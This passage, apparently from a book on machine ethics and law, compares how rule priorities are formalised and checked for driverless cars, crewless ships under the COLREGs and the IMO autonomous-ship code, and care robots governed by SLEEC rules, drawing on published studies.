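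Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, found a shortcut that combines a car's scores for breaking ranked rules into a single number. To score each rule, they express it in signal temporal logic, which measures how badly the car breaks it, and round the result to a whole number with a fixed maximum. Rounding stops trivial differences from deciding what the car does, since driving half a kilometre per hour over the limit can score the same as driving one kilometre per hour over. In their example, a car meets a broken-down vehicle and the rules are, in order, to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in lane.

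| Trajectory | Collision (0–1) | Lack of progress (0–6) | Out of lane (0–3) | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass, then return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass faster without returning | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay behind the vehicle | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hit the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The combined number is 32 × collision + 4 × lack of progress + out of lane. This weighted sum avoids the problem in the cyclist example because the worst possible scores on the two lower rules add up to 4 × 6 + 3 = 27, which is less than the 32 for a collision.

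The maximum scores make this work, but they discard information. Here and in the main test, every collision scores 1, so hitting a bollard counts the same as hitting a pedestrian under the collision rule. Halder and colleagues note that a finer scale is possible, and a real car would need one.

The main test used 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated traffic situations, and twelve ranked rules, including the Munich group's safe-distance rule. The new method took 0.38 seconds on average to produce a plan. The rule-by-rule method took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51% of the scenarios. A car at 50 km/h travels about 5 metres in 0.38 seconds, so the new method is still rather slow for traffic, and the researchers have not yet tested it on a road.

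The twelve-rule ranking also has a flaw that does not appear in the small example. Read strictly, it would leave the car behind the van, because it ranks staying in lane sixth and keeping to the schedule last, and its rule against holding up traffic exempts a car stuck behind a slow vehicle.

Uncertainty causes a similar problem. Pulling out nearly always adds some risk of a collision, so a car that had to minimise that risk before considering anything else might never pass the van. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives each rule a threshold of acceptable risk, below which the car goes by the next rule. The choice of threshold can matter as much as the ranking. Suppose waiting carries a collision risk of 1 in 10 million and pulling out a risk of 5 in 10 million. If the threshold is 10 in 10 million, both are acceptable and the car pulls out, but if it is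 2 in 10 million, the car waits.

### Asking drivers to compare

*The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), by Helou, Dusi and colleagues at Motional, nuTonomy's successor, tested whether a ranking of rules matches what people think is reasonable. Sixty-five people with long driving experience in North America watched pairs of simulated videos, in which a car got through the same situation in two different ways, and chose the more reasonable one. The study collected about 40,000 answers on 1,682 pairs from 92 situations.

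For 45% of the pairs, more than nine in ten people made the same choice. For 11%, the split was 60 to 40 or closer.

Experts had written a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing the answers. It left 118 pairs undecided, mostly because one trajectory passed too close to a vehicle on the left and the other too close to one on the right. On the rest, it matched the crowd's overall verdict 78.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the typical participant. A machine-learning model trained on the answers reached 82.3%, but in one case it rated hitting a pedestrian as better than hitting a vehicle, whereas 29 of 34 people chose the opposite. The rulebook can't make that mistake, because its top rule forbids hitting pedestrians and cyclists.

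One pair of videos closely resembles the choice between squeezing past the van and crossing the line. In one, the car came much too close to a vehicle on its right. In the other, it strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road, which the rulebook ranked as worse. All 14 people who judged the pair preferred the second. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a violation of a higher-ranked rule if it is small enough, and learning the cut-off from judgements like these.

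The study covered only sunny weather and roads without traffic lights, stop signs or cyclists, and the other road users never reacted to the car. Another limitation is that the videos didn't always show whether a collision had happened. Participants also compared particular trajectories, which is much easier than agreeing on a general order of rules.

There may be no single ranking that works in every situation. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) tested a different rulebook on the same answers and matched about 81% of them. Re-ranking the groups of rules separately for each situation raised this to 85–86%. They seem to have chosen and scored these rankings on the same answers, so the real gain is probably smaller. Still, one of their examples makes a convincing case for re-ranking. When pedestrians walked up close to the car, the default ranking made it swerve to keep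 its distance, while most people wanted it to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. The definition of a rule also matters. Checking whether just the centre of the car, rather than the whole car, was on the correct side of the road changed the preferred trajectory in 69 pairs.

Researchers sometimes discard the contested cases. *DriveJudge* (2026) describes removing pairs with no clear human preference from another set of driving comparisons. One removed example shows a car edging across a double yellow line because a truck has stopped in front of it. Removing such pairs makes the benchmark tidier, but a planner could do well on it without being tested on the van problem.

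### Who may rank the law

A company has no authority to rank one statute below another, let alone below its own wish to keep its cars moving. If a legislature bans crossing a solid line without exceptions, the ban still applies to a car that is stuck.

The objection is stronger when the ranking protects the company. In one of nuTonomy's simulations, a car travelling at 9.5 m/s suddenly detects two oncoming vehicles about 12 metres away, one of them in the car's own lane, and cannot brake in time. Swerving into the opposite lane would give it more room to slow down before hitting the other vehicle. With a single rule against collisions, it swerves. With a higher-ranked rule against collisions where the car is at fault, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle there at about 4 m/s, which is a harder crash but leaves the company in a better legal position.

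Censi and colleagues largely accept the objection. They write that priorities concerning safety and liability should be set in national or global regulations, after an informed public debate, rather than by engineers. Manufacturers would settle only the remaining details. A partial order suits this arrangement because a regulator can publish the few priorities it is sure of, and companies can refine them without overturning any.

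Until regulators do that, a company might reply that the law already ranks its rules in an emergency. Many legal systems recognise a defence of necessity for breaking a rule to prevent a greater harm. German law on minor offences, for instance, requires a present danger that the person cannot avert in any other way, and the interest they protect must substantially outweigh the one they harm. That would cover a car that crosses the line to avoid a child, but probably not the van, because a late passenger is not in danger. Courts also judge necessity case by case, whereas a rulebook applies to every car in a fleet.

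Another reply is that people expect drivers to go round the van. Prakken's point about socially acceptable violations applies here, and a police officer would probably take no action against a careful driver who did it. But crossing the line is still illegal, and a company that writes it into its software plans to break the law every time the situation arises, whereas a driver makes one decision on the spot. If the public wants cars to go round, a legislature can add the exception.

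Halder and colleagues propose that a safety operator or an automated checking system, separate from the planner, approve each deliberate violation. Without approval, the car would carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. An automated checker has no more legal authority than the planner, and the same company may well have written both. A human operator can take responsibility, and German law already lets a person outside the vehicle approve certain manoeuvres. Asking an operator would work for the van, since waiting another half-minute does little harm. When a child runs into the road, there is no time to ask, so the ranking has to be in the software already, but the case for necessity is also strongest then. Under full autonomy, nobody is available to approve the crossing, so the car would have to stay behind the van unless it had a legal exception or a ranking set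 by a public authority.

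## Collision rules at sea and ships without crews

A driverless car that crosses a solid line to pass a stopped van breaks the law unless a legislature has written an exception. Ships already have a general exception in Rule 2 of the 1972 international collision regulations (COLREGs), which may require a ship to depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger. Those other rules are easy to program where they specify angles, but not where they appeal to good seamanship.

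### Three encounters and their angles

The main steering rules apply to two ships that can see each other. There are three types of encounter between two ships under engine power that might collide.

| Encounter | Definition | Duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overtaking (Rule 13) | One ship comes up on the other from more than 22.5° behind its beam | The overtaking ship keeps clear; the other holds its course and speed |
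| Head-on (Rule 14) | The ships are on opposite or nearly opposite courses | Both turn right |
| Crossing (Rule 15) | Their courses cross in any other way | The ship with the other on its right keeps clear, if possible without passing ahead; the other holds its course and speed |

The give-way vessel must keep clear, and the stand-on vessel must hold its course and speed. The overtaking limit is 22.5° behind the beam, which is the direction straight out to a ship's side, so it lies 90 + 22.5 = 112.5° from the bow. The coloured sidelights stop at the same angle, so at night a ship that sees only the other's white stern light is overtaking.

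Rule 14 describes a head-on encounter by what a sailor would see, such as both of the other ship's sidelights at once, and gives no angle for "nearly" opposite courses. A sailor who is in doubt must assume that the encounter is head-on.

The exact angle of approach also causes trouble. If a faster ship approaches from 110° to the right of a slower ship's bow, it is crossing, and the slower ship must give way. If it approaches from 115°, it is overtaking and must give way. A rolling ship could easily produce a measurement error of five degrees, enough to reverse which ship must give way.

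None of this applies in fog, when ships can't see each other and a separate rule with no stand-on vessel takes over. The rules count ships as in sight only when one "can be observed visually" from the other. This phrase has open texture, because it doesn't settle whether observation by a camera on an empty bridge counts.

### One crossing, minute by minute

Suppose ship A, a crewless freighter, is heading north at 5 metres per second (about 10 knots). Ship B is heading east at the same speed. Each is 6 kilometres from the point where their courses cross, so they will collide in 20 minutes. A is on B's right, so B must give way. B's compass bearing from A stays constant, at 45° off A's left bow, which is the classic sign of a collision course.

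| Minutes to collision | Distance apart | What B should do | What A should do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 8.5 km | Take early and substantial action | Hold course and speed |
| 8 | 3.4 km | Still give way, though it has done nothing so far | Sound at least five short blasts; it may now manoeuvre |
| 2 | 0.85 km | Still turn, though turning alone is no longer enough | It must now do whatever best helps to avoid the collision |

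Rule 17 does not specify times in minutes. It allows A to act as soon as it is "apparent" that B is not taking appropriate action, and eight minutes is one possible reading of "apparent". A must act once B can no longer prevent the collision alone. The table assumes that B needs two minutes to get clear with its rudder hard over. If B is a laden tanker that needs five minutes, A's duty to act begins at 2.1 kilometres, but A's software may not have data on how tightly B can turn.

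How quickly A can manoeuvre also matters. If A needs four minutes to get clear by itself, then at two minutes, when its duty to act begins, it can avoid B only with B's help. A ship programmed with the "must" but not the "may" would obey Rule 17 and still collide with a ship whose watchkeeper was asleep.

When A uses its permission, it should avoid turning left if it can. Suppose A turns left through 90° at eight minutes, just as B finally turns right through 90°. The two ships are then on course to collide at a different spot eight minutes later.

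### Words that need numbers

In *Staying on Spec*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) programmed a model tugboat to recognise encounters and turn away. They chose numerical values that the collision rules leave unspecified. The times they chose suit a small laboratory pool but would be far too short at sea.

| Words in the rules | What a designer must choose | Value for the model tug |
| --- | --- | --- |
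| "nearly reciprocal courses" | Width of the head-on sector | 10° either side of the bow |
| "risk of collision" | How far ahead to look | 10 seconds |
| "ample time" | When to start turning | When an encounter looks likely to last from 1 to 2.5 seconds ahead |
| "readily apparent" | Size of the turn | About 46° |

Their test for collision risk divides the distance between the ships by the look-ahead time and compares the result with the ships' relative speed. A and B approach each other at 7.1 metres per second, so the test would flag the risk at 4.2 kilometres with a ten-minute look-ahead and at 8.5 kilometres with a twenty-minute one. When Dietrich and colleagues raised the look-ahead from 10 to 20 seconds in simulation, the average turn began 4.0 seconds into the run instead of 6.8. The test is deliberately cautious. It ignores the direction of the relative speed, so it can also flag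 a ship that will pass well ahead.

The chosen angles leave some encounters covered by neither the head-on formula nor the crossing formula. Two ships at equal speed on a collision course see each other at the same angle off the bow. If that angle is 8°, their courses are 16° away from exactly opposite. Neither formula then applies, because the head-on formula requires courses within 10° of opposite and the crossing formula requires the other ship to be more than 10° off the bow. The tug's allowance for uncertainty would catch some of these cases. A human officer wouldn't have this problem, because Rule 14 requires an officer in doubt to assume the encounter is head-on.

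Rule 2 is harder to put into numbers because it both allows departures from the rules and provides that following them does not excuse a ship that neglects a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen". The general article in Dutch traffic law that Prakken describes has much the same two effects. A program could apply Rules 13 to 17 perfectly and the ship's owner could still be at fault, for example because the ship held its course towards a fishing boat that was visibly on fire.

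To let a ship depart from the rules, a designer has to define "immediate danger", perhaps as a minimum time or distance. If the threshold is too high, the ship abandons the rules while the other crew still expects it to follow them, and if it is too low, the ship follows them until it is too late to avoid a collision.

### Formulas for two ships

Hanna Krasowski and Matthias Althoff expressed the COLREGs in temporal logic in *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules* (2021). They tested the formulas on recorded tracks of more than 1,200 vessels in US coastal waters. These tracks are a limited check on the formulas because they don't show what two crews agreed by radio, so a turn that looks illegal may have been a sensible arrangement between them.

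*Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) ranks the rules in a rulebook and adds a formula for emergencies. The rulebook covers two power-driven vessels on the open sea.

The give-way rules share a pattern, which Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, also use. An encounter exists when the other ship's position, its heading and the possibility of a collision all fit. The duty to give way then depends on this condition:

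¬encounter ∧ G[Δt, tₚ](encounter)

The give-way vessel must change course if there is no encounter now but there is one at every moment from the next time step, Δt, until time tₚ. The first condition identifies the start of the encounter, as in the Munich rule on cutting in. The second stops a ship from reacting each time a wave swings its bow across the edge of a sector, but a longer tₚ requires the ship to predict further ahead.

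### A tugboat and a drillship in a tank

In the tank trial, a one-metre tugboat met a 2.6-metre model drillship, in still water and in waves about 3 centimetres high. The tug used one of three monitors to decide when to turn. The simplest calculated the time to closest approach from the ships' current movements. The second evaluated temporal-logic formulas on a single predicted path for the drillship. The third evaluated them on the range of positions the drillship might reach within 2.5 seconds, which the researchers had estimated from 1,500 simulated runs. This third monitor made the tug turn if any of those possible movements would count as an encounter.

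Each monitor had 40 runs. The counts below follow from the published rates.

| Monitor | Encounters missed | Collisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to closest approach | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal logic, one predicted path | 5 | 5 |
| Temporal logic, range of positions | 0 | 0 |

The third monitor clearly looks better than the second, which suggests that a formula's performance is limited by the quality of the prediction it uses. The third monitor had one fewer collision in 40 runs than the simplest monitor, a difference that could easily be luck. The simplest monitor also made the tug turn earlier on average in three of the four combinations of encounter and water. Dietrich and colleagues object that it sometimes triggered too soon and sometimes too late.

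The trial also showed how easily an encounter can shift from one category to another. For each monitor, the researchers set up ten head-on runs and ten crossings in still water, and the same number of each in waves. The number of runs that turned out head-on ranged from 6 to 12, because small errors in the starting direction moved a ship from one sector to another. A real ship that misjudges the category may hold its course when it should turn.

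### Three ships

The COLREGs describe encounters between two ships. If three ships at equal speed approach the same point from directions 120° apart, each sees one ship 30° off its right bow and another 30° off its left. Each must give way to the ship on its right and hold its course for the ship on its left, but it can't do both at the same time.

In this case, the three ships can easily avoid a collision if they all turn right and go round the point like cars at a roundabout, although each breaks its duty to stand on. A designer could get this result by ranking the duty to give way above the duty to stand on. But if a fourth ship is overtaking close on one ship's right side, turning right may cause a collision. The rules don't specify which duty comes first, so crews rely on Rule 2 and seamanship.

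The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 28 with eight ships to 66 with twelve. A manoeuvre that resolves one encounter can start another. Dietrich and colleagues leave encounters between more than two vessels to future work.

In *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution*, Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues (2026) put up to eight small robot boats in a 100 by 60 metre area of a river to "rescue" 40 simulated swimmers. Each boat scores every possible heading and speed for how well it serves the rescue, how well it complies with the COLREGs towards each nearby boat, and whether it keeps the boat inside the area. The boat then picks the heading and speed with the highest weighted total. As with the penalty totals for cars, a big enough gain on one score can outweigh a violation on another. Here that is intentional, because a boat may need to break a right-of-way rule to reach someone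 who is drowning.

The boats avoided collisions and rescued swimmers effectively, as did a team of twelve in simulation. But in addition to the COLREG scores, Gonzalez and colleagues used a separate safety filter that overrides a boat's controls to keep it 13 metres from every other boat, assuming the others might turn towards it at full speed. The filter uses only distance and ignores which boat should give way. The river trial is therefore good evidence that crowded robot boats can avoid each other, but weaker evidence that pairwise rules are enough.

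### The code for autonomous ships

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for maritime autonomous surface ships. The Code took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). It covers cargo ships and is not mandatory, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) also notes. In December 2026, the IMO's safety committee is due to start work on a trial phase to collect experience with the Code. A binding version should follow by July 2030 and enter into force on 1 January 2032. The Code exempts warships, so it would not apply to the navy robots with mission graphs.

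The annexes to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) contain the full text of the Code, which describes how each of a ship's functions operates (autonomously or remotely, with or without people on board) rather than giving the whole ship one level of autonomy. The mode can change during a voyage. For example, a ship might navigate by itself in mid-ocean before someone ashore steers it into port. For each mode, the owner must document who or what performs each function, who supervises it, and from where.

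Under the Code, an autonomous ship should comply with the COLREGs and has no privileges over other ships. The Code adds no numerical limits to the COLREGs. Decisions to change course or speed should be "timely", which is no easier to program than the COLREGs' "ample time". An evasive manoeuvre should not create another situation with intolerable risk. This is a reasonable instruction when three ships meet, but it doesn't specify how to choose the manoeuvre.

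A designer can partly avoid the problem by limiting where the ship operates. Every ship needs an "operational envelope", a description of its capabilities and limits, much like a car's operational design domain. The Code's template suggests a traffic limit, such as no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles, and leaves X to the applicant. But a ship can't control the traffic around it. If an approaching fishing fleet takes it outside its envelope, it should enter a fallback state, the maritime counterpart of a minimal risk condition.

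### A master ashore

Under the Code, every ship should have a human master who is responsible for it in every mode and has the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but must be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time, and a new master needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over. Operators should always be ready to take over autonomous functions. The Code therefore provides for mission supervision rather than full autonomy, at least while the link to the ship works.

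A remote operations centre needs a certificate for each ship it operates. Its staff should be able to:

- keep a proper watch and communicate with the ship and with others, such as ports and people in distress;
- see whether the link is working, which systems they can control and who has control at the moment;
- notice when the ship leaves its operational envelope;
- take over navigation immediately, through controls independent of the autonomous system;
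- hand control to another centre without a gap and without two places steering at once.

One centre may run several ships, although adding a second can require a new review of its approval. If two ships need help at the same time, an operator who could handle either one alone may not be able to handle both.

The main volume of IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that one delegation doubted that anyone had enough experience to treat a remote centre as part of a ship's bridge. The final text lets each government decide. The committee saw no need for separate provisions on how a master may delegate duties, and it postponed binding training standards for remote crews.

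### When the link fails

The ship's operators should monitor the connection and have measures ready for its loss, including a fallback state when necessary. If communication fails after a security incident, such as a cyberattack, the ship should enter a fallback state and stay there until a secure link returns. The state must be defined and risk-assessed in advance, and it should avoid harm to people, other ships and the environment. A ship may need more than one fallback state, depending on the risks.

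The Code doesn't specify whether the ship should stop, anchor, hold its position or continue under its own software. Stopping can conflict with the COLREGs, even though it sounds safest. Suppose that in the crossing above, B gives way properly at twelve minutes by turning 45° to the right. B is then pointing at A's current position, which is a normal way to pass behind a moving ship. If A carries on, they pass about 1.9 kilometres apart. If A loses its link just then and stops, it breaks its duty to hold its speed, and B is heading almost straight for it.

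B would have about 17 minutes to notice, so an alert crew would turn again. In a busy strait, B would have much less time. A might not be able to claim the status of a vessel "not under command", because the COLREGs reserve it for ships that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require, and a ship with working engines and navigation software can still manoeuvre.

A better fallback might be to finish any encounter already under way before slowing down. For those minutes, the ship would in effect be fully autonomous, and the master ashore would be responsible for it but unable to contact it.

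## Care robots and rules with exceptions

Rule 2 of the COLREGs covers every emergency at sea with one general exception. Researchers who write rules for care robots, many of them at the University of York in England, instead write out each exception. Their SLEEC rules draw on social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. One of these rules specifies when a robot that helps people dress should open the curtains. Statutes aren't that detailed, so somebody has to work out the answer from a principle such as privacy.

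### From a principle to a rule

Townsend, Paterson and Arvind (2022) set out the original method in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) describe its current form in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*. Their example is ALMI, a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps its user cook pasta and calls for help after a fall or a fire. The ALMI team chose these tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

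1. The developers list what the robot can sense and do. The list contains events, which happen at a moment (a smoke alarm sounds), and measures, which the robot can look up at any time (whether the user is busy).
2. Ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users pick the principles that matter for this robot. They draw on law and professional codes, but also on customs and religious doctrines.
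3. For each principle they choose a proxy, something concrete that can stand in for it. For autonomy, the proxy is the user's assent, which ALMI can check by voice recognition.
4. They write a rule that connects the proxy to the robot's abilities.

If a rule needs a fact that the robot can't sense, the group goes back and adds the ability or rewrites the rule. With slightly simplified names, ALMI's rule for falls is:

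when PersonOnFloor then CallForHelp within 4 minutes, unless (not personAgrees) then not CallForHelp within 4 minutes

In a rule, "when" gives the trigger and "then" gives the response. "Within" sets the deadline for a required action or the length of a ban. "Unless" introduces an exception, called a defeater. An optional "otherwise" part gives a fallback if the robot misses its deadline. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that the rules govern how a robot responds to circumstances, not its overall task.

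### The curtain rule in every case

The dressing robot's rule has two exceptions. The robot opens the curtains when the user asks. If the user is undressed, it keeps them closed and explains why, but even then it opens them if the user is also highly distressed.

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate this into ordinary logic:

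(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

The first three letters stand for facts: the user asks (a), is dressed (d), is highly distressed (h). The others stand for duties: open the curtains (o), don't open them (n), say why (s). The three yes-or-no facts give eight combinations. In the four where the user hasn't asked, the rule neither requires nor forbids anything, so a robot that opens the curtains on an undressed person without being asked complies with it.

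The table covers the other four, first under the rule as written and then with its exceptions reversed: open, unless the user is distressed, in which case open, unless the user is undressed, in which case keep closed and explain.

| The user asks and is | Rule as written | Order swapped, each exception inside the one before | Order swapped, last exception that holds wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
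| Dressed, calm | Open | Open | Open |
| Dressed, distressed | Open | Open | Open |
| Undressed, calm | Keep closed, explain | Open | Keep closed, explain |
| Undressed, distressed | Open | Keep closed, explain | Keep closed, explain |

The swapped rule has two columns because researchers disagree about what a chain of "unless" clauses means. Troquard and colleagues place each exception inside the previous one, so the second matters only if the first holds. On that reading, the swapped rule exposes the calm user and refuses the distressed one, which is backwards. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines a version of the language in which the last exception that holds takes precedence. The swapped rule then refuses every undressed user, distressed or not.

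The two readings of the rule as written lead to the same behaviour only because the response to distress is the same as the default. Suppose the last clause instead required the robot to open the curtains and call a carer. If the user were dressed and distressed, the robot would do both under the second reading but only open the curtains under the first. A lawyer and a programmer could therefore approve the same rule but expect the robot to behave differently.

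The rule "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" also does not, in logic, forbid the robot to open them when the user is undressed. Similarly, if Ana attends a meeting unless she is in Rome, she may still join from Rome by video. Most people would understand the curtain rule as including a ban, but it includes one only if someone adds "in which case keep them closed".

### Looking for mistakes in a set of rules

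Feng and colleagues check a set of rules for several kinds of mistake. The most obvious is a conflict, in which two rules require incompatible actions. Some conflicts arise every time a rule applies. For example, if one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a dressed user's request, and another forbids it to open them for 40 minutes after any request, the robot must break one of the rules whenever a dressed user asks.

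A conflict between rules is harder to spot when it takes three rules to cause it. Suppose a robot must call a carer within 5 minutes of a fall, must unlock the front door within 5 minutes of calling a carer, and must keep the door locked for 10 minutes after a fall. Each rule is defensible, but the robot will break at least one of them after every fall.

A rule is redundant if the other rules already imply it. Suppose the robot must signal at once when a dressed user asks it to open the curtains, and must open them within 20 minutes of the signal. A separate rule to open them within 30 minutes of the request is then redundant, but it stops being redundant if someone raises the 20-minute limit to 40. Redundant rules do no harm at first, but somebody may later edit one rule and forget the other.

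The remaining checks test whether the rules block behaviour people want or allow behaviour they fear. If the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call, it will be gone within 25 minutes of the fall. These rules are too restrictive if its designers want it to stay for 30. A set of rules is insufficient if a robot could obey all of them and still do something bad. For example, the curtain rule with a bare "unless" is insufficient to protect privacy.

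ALMI's rule for falls is too restrictive because it forbids the robot to call for help unless the user agrees, and an unconscious user can't agree. Calinescu and colleagues fix this by limiting the ban to users who are responsive and don't agree. The robot then needs a new ability to tell whether the user is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether anyone answers. The checker can find this kind of mistake only after somebody has listed "call for help when the user is unresponsive" as something the robot must be able to do.

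### A conflict that depends on the clock

ALMI also has a rule for fires: when the smoke alarm sounds, call for help within 2 minutes. Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help, so the robot may not call until minute 4, and then the alarm sounds. (The paper gives the ban as four minutes in one place and three in another. The figures here use four.)

| Alarm sounds at minute | Robot must call by | Robot may not call until | Can it obey both rules? |
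| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | No |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | No |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | Yes, by calling after minute 4 |

Software can find this conflict in two ways. One uses process algebra, a notation that describes systems as sequences of events. A tool turns each rule into a process, with an event called "tock" for each minute that passes. A model checker then runs the processes together through every possible sequence. After a fall, a refusal, an alarm and two tocks, the fire rule allows no more time to pass without a call, but the fall rule forbids one. Nothing can happen next, so the checker reports that sequence as a conflict.

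The other way is satisfiability checking, which asks whether any values make a formula true. If F is the time of the fall and A the time of a later alarm, the rules conflict when the deadline falls inside the ban:

F ≤ A and A + 2 ≤ F + 4

F = 0 and A = 1 satisfy this because 3 is less than 4, so the solver reports that situation. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to 1 minute, which changes the second part to A + 2 ≤ F + 1. No alarm after the fall can satisfy that inequality.

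Shortening the ban doesn't remove every conflict, because the alarm may come before the fall. If the alarm sounds at 0 seconds and the user falls at 90 and refuses help, the shorter ban lasts until 150 seconds, past the deadline of 120. The robot can avoid this by calling as soon as the alarm sounds, but not if it waits the full two minutes. An exception for fire in the fall rule would cover this case but not an alarm after the fall, because the robot evaluates exceptions when the user falls. The rules therefore need both the shorter ban and the exception, or a priority for the fire rule. Calinescu and colleagues also mention such a priority for the software that enforces the rules at runtime.

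The shorter ban also leaves the robot free to call for help against the user's wishes after one minute, and no solver reports this problem.

The process-algebra tool compares rules in pairs, while Feng and colleagues' satisfiability checker examines the whole set. But the checker can miss a conflict that arises only because one duty will later trigger another, so the rules may still conflict even when it reports no problems.

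Troquard and colleagues use a third technique, logic programming, mainly to work out a robot's duties from the facts of its current situation. They prove that this is hard in the worst case, meaning no known method is fast for every set of rules. It is easy, however, for a rule the size of the curtain rule.

### Checking the robot against the rules

Once the rules are consistent, engineers have to show that the robot obeys them. They draw its behaviour in RoboChart, a diagram language with a precise mathematical meaning, and use a model checker to test whether the diagram satisfies the rules.

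In Calinescu and colleagues' example, the designers have let ALMI finish what it is doing before it deals with an emergency. The checker finds a run in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. Three minutes pass before the robot abandons the pasta task and two more before it calls for help, which breaks the four-minute limit. The designers then have to change the diagram. Once the diagram passes the check, other tools can turn it into code.

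This formally verifies a model and, as is usual with such verification, doesn't guarantee that the robot will detect real events. If the camera doesn't detect a fall, the event that triggers the rule never occurs, so the robot counts as complying even though its user is still lying on the floor.

### What the checkers found in 233 rules

Feng and colleagues tried their checker on nine systems, including ALMI, the dressing robot, a robot for hospital emergency departments and a factory robot. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules and reviewed them by hand. The checker took less than a minute per system on a laptop.

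| Mistake | Number found |
| --- | --- |
| Rule that can never apply without a violation | 0 |
| Conflict in particular situations | 20 |
| Redundant rule | 8 |
| Rules too restrictive for a purpose of the system | 2 |
| Rules insufficient to prevent something undesirable | 38 |

These add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62. The checker also raised six concerns about insufficiency that the rule writers dismissed.

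The 20 conflicts are the best argument for the software, because a careful human review had missed them. Each involved two or three rules and depended on two or three of 20 to 33 measures. But over half of the mistakes were gaps, and the software can find a gap only if somebody has first described the bad outcome.

It is less clear how well people without technical training could manage alone. The rule writers had no part in building the checker, but they were co-authors of the paper, and the checker's developers sat in on the sessions. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first version frustrated its users. It didn't point out typing errors or undefined events, so they had to guess what was wrong, and its reports listed every measure, relevant or not. (For the same number of rules, this paper counts 40 mistakes and doesn't explain the difference.) A new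 version fixed many of these problems, and a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer all solved problems faster with it. That is encouraging, but the test had only four participants.

### What language models have added

The checkers treat the names of events as meaningless labels, so they miss the conflict between a rule that mutes notifications when the battery is low and a rule that sends the user a low-battery warning. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to propose connections between the meanings of events for the same nine systems. The non-technical experts accepted 53 of its 103 proposals. Adding those to the rules revealed 13 new mistakes, including six rules that could never apply without a violation.

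GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones would probably make fewer bad suggestions. But some connections depend on the particular system. In the hospital robot's rules, "user" and "patient" mean the same thing only because patients are the robot's only users, and a model has to be given this information.

The same study shows why people need a checker. A lawyer and a doctor who followed the step-by-step method wrote 57 rules for a robot that helps people with dementia. The rules contained 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies, and there were too many rules to check by hand. When two pairs of experts used the method with the checker, they removed every mistake within three rounds but took at least twice as long.

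Language models can also explain what a checker has found. A model checker reports a conflict as a string of events and tocks, which means little to an ethicist. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) adds a language model that describes the situation in plain English and suggests two repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each had 25 minutes to repair four rules. Both groups repaired all four with the model's help and only two without it.

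Both groups used the model first and worked without it second, when they had more practice, so its benefit may be larger than it looks. But some of the suggested repairs contained syntax errors. A more serious risk is that a tired committee accepts the first repair that removes the warning, such as cutting the ban on calling for help to one minute.

### When people disagree about the rule

All this assumes that the experts can agree on what the robot should do, but the curtain rule is open to dispute. Under it, the robot refuses a calm adult who wants the curtains open in their own room, but opens them if the person becomes upset. A defender of privacy may agree with the rule, while a defender of autonomy may object that the user has already taken the neighbours into account and that people will learn from the rule to shout at the robot.

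Calinescu and colleagues accept that people may interpret a value differently and that values can clash. They call for deliberation methods that would help a group decide which value comes first, and for a formal test of when the group has discussed enough. Neither exists yet in a form they can recommend. If the group still can't agree, they would cancel the robot and count that as a good outcome, because it prevents a machine that violates people's norms. This position is consistent, but a company that has already paid for the robot will be reluctant to cancel it. Cancelling also harms some people, such as someone who falls at home and has no robot to call for help.

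In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues offer a more practical way to resolve some disputes. Their robot gives people medication and must choose between respecting a person's autonomy and preventing harm. They use stakeholders' views to map the decision step by step, then write the result as a rule with exceptions. The right action depends on how urgently the person needs the medicine. People who disagree about autonomy in general may well agree that someone can wait for a vitamin pill but not for insulin.

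### Sensing distress

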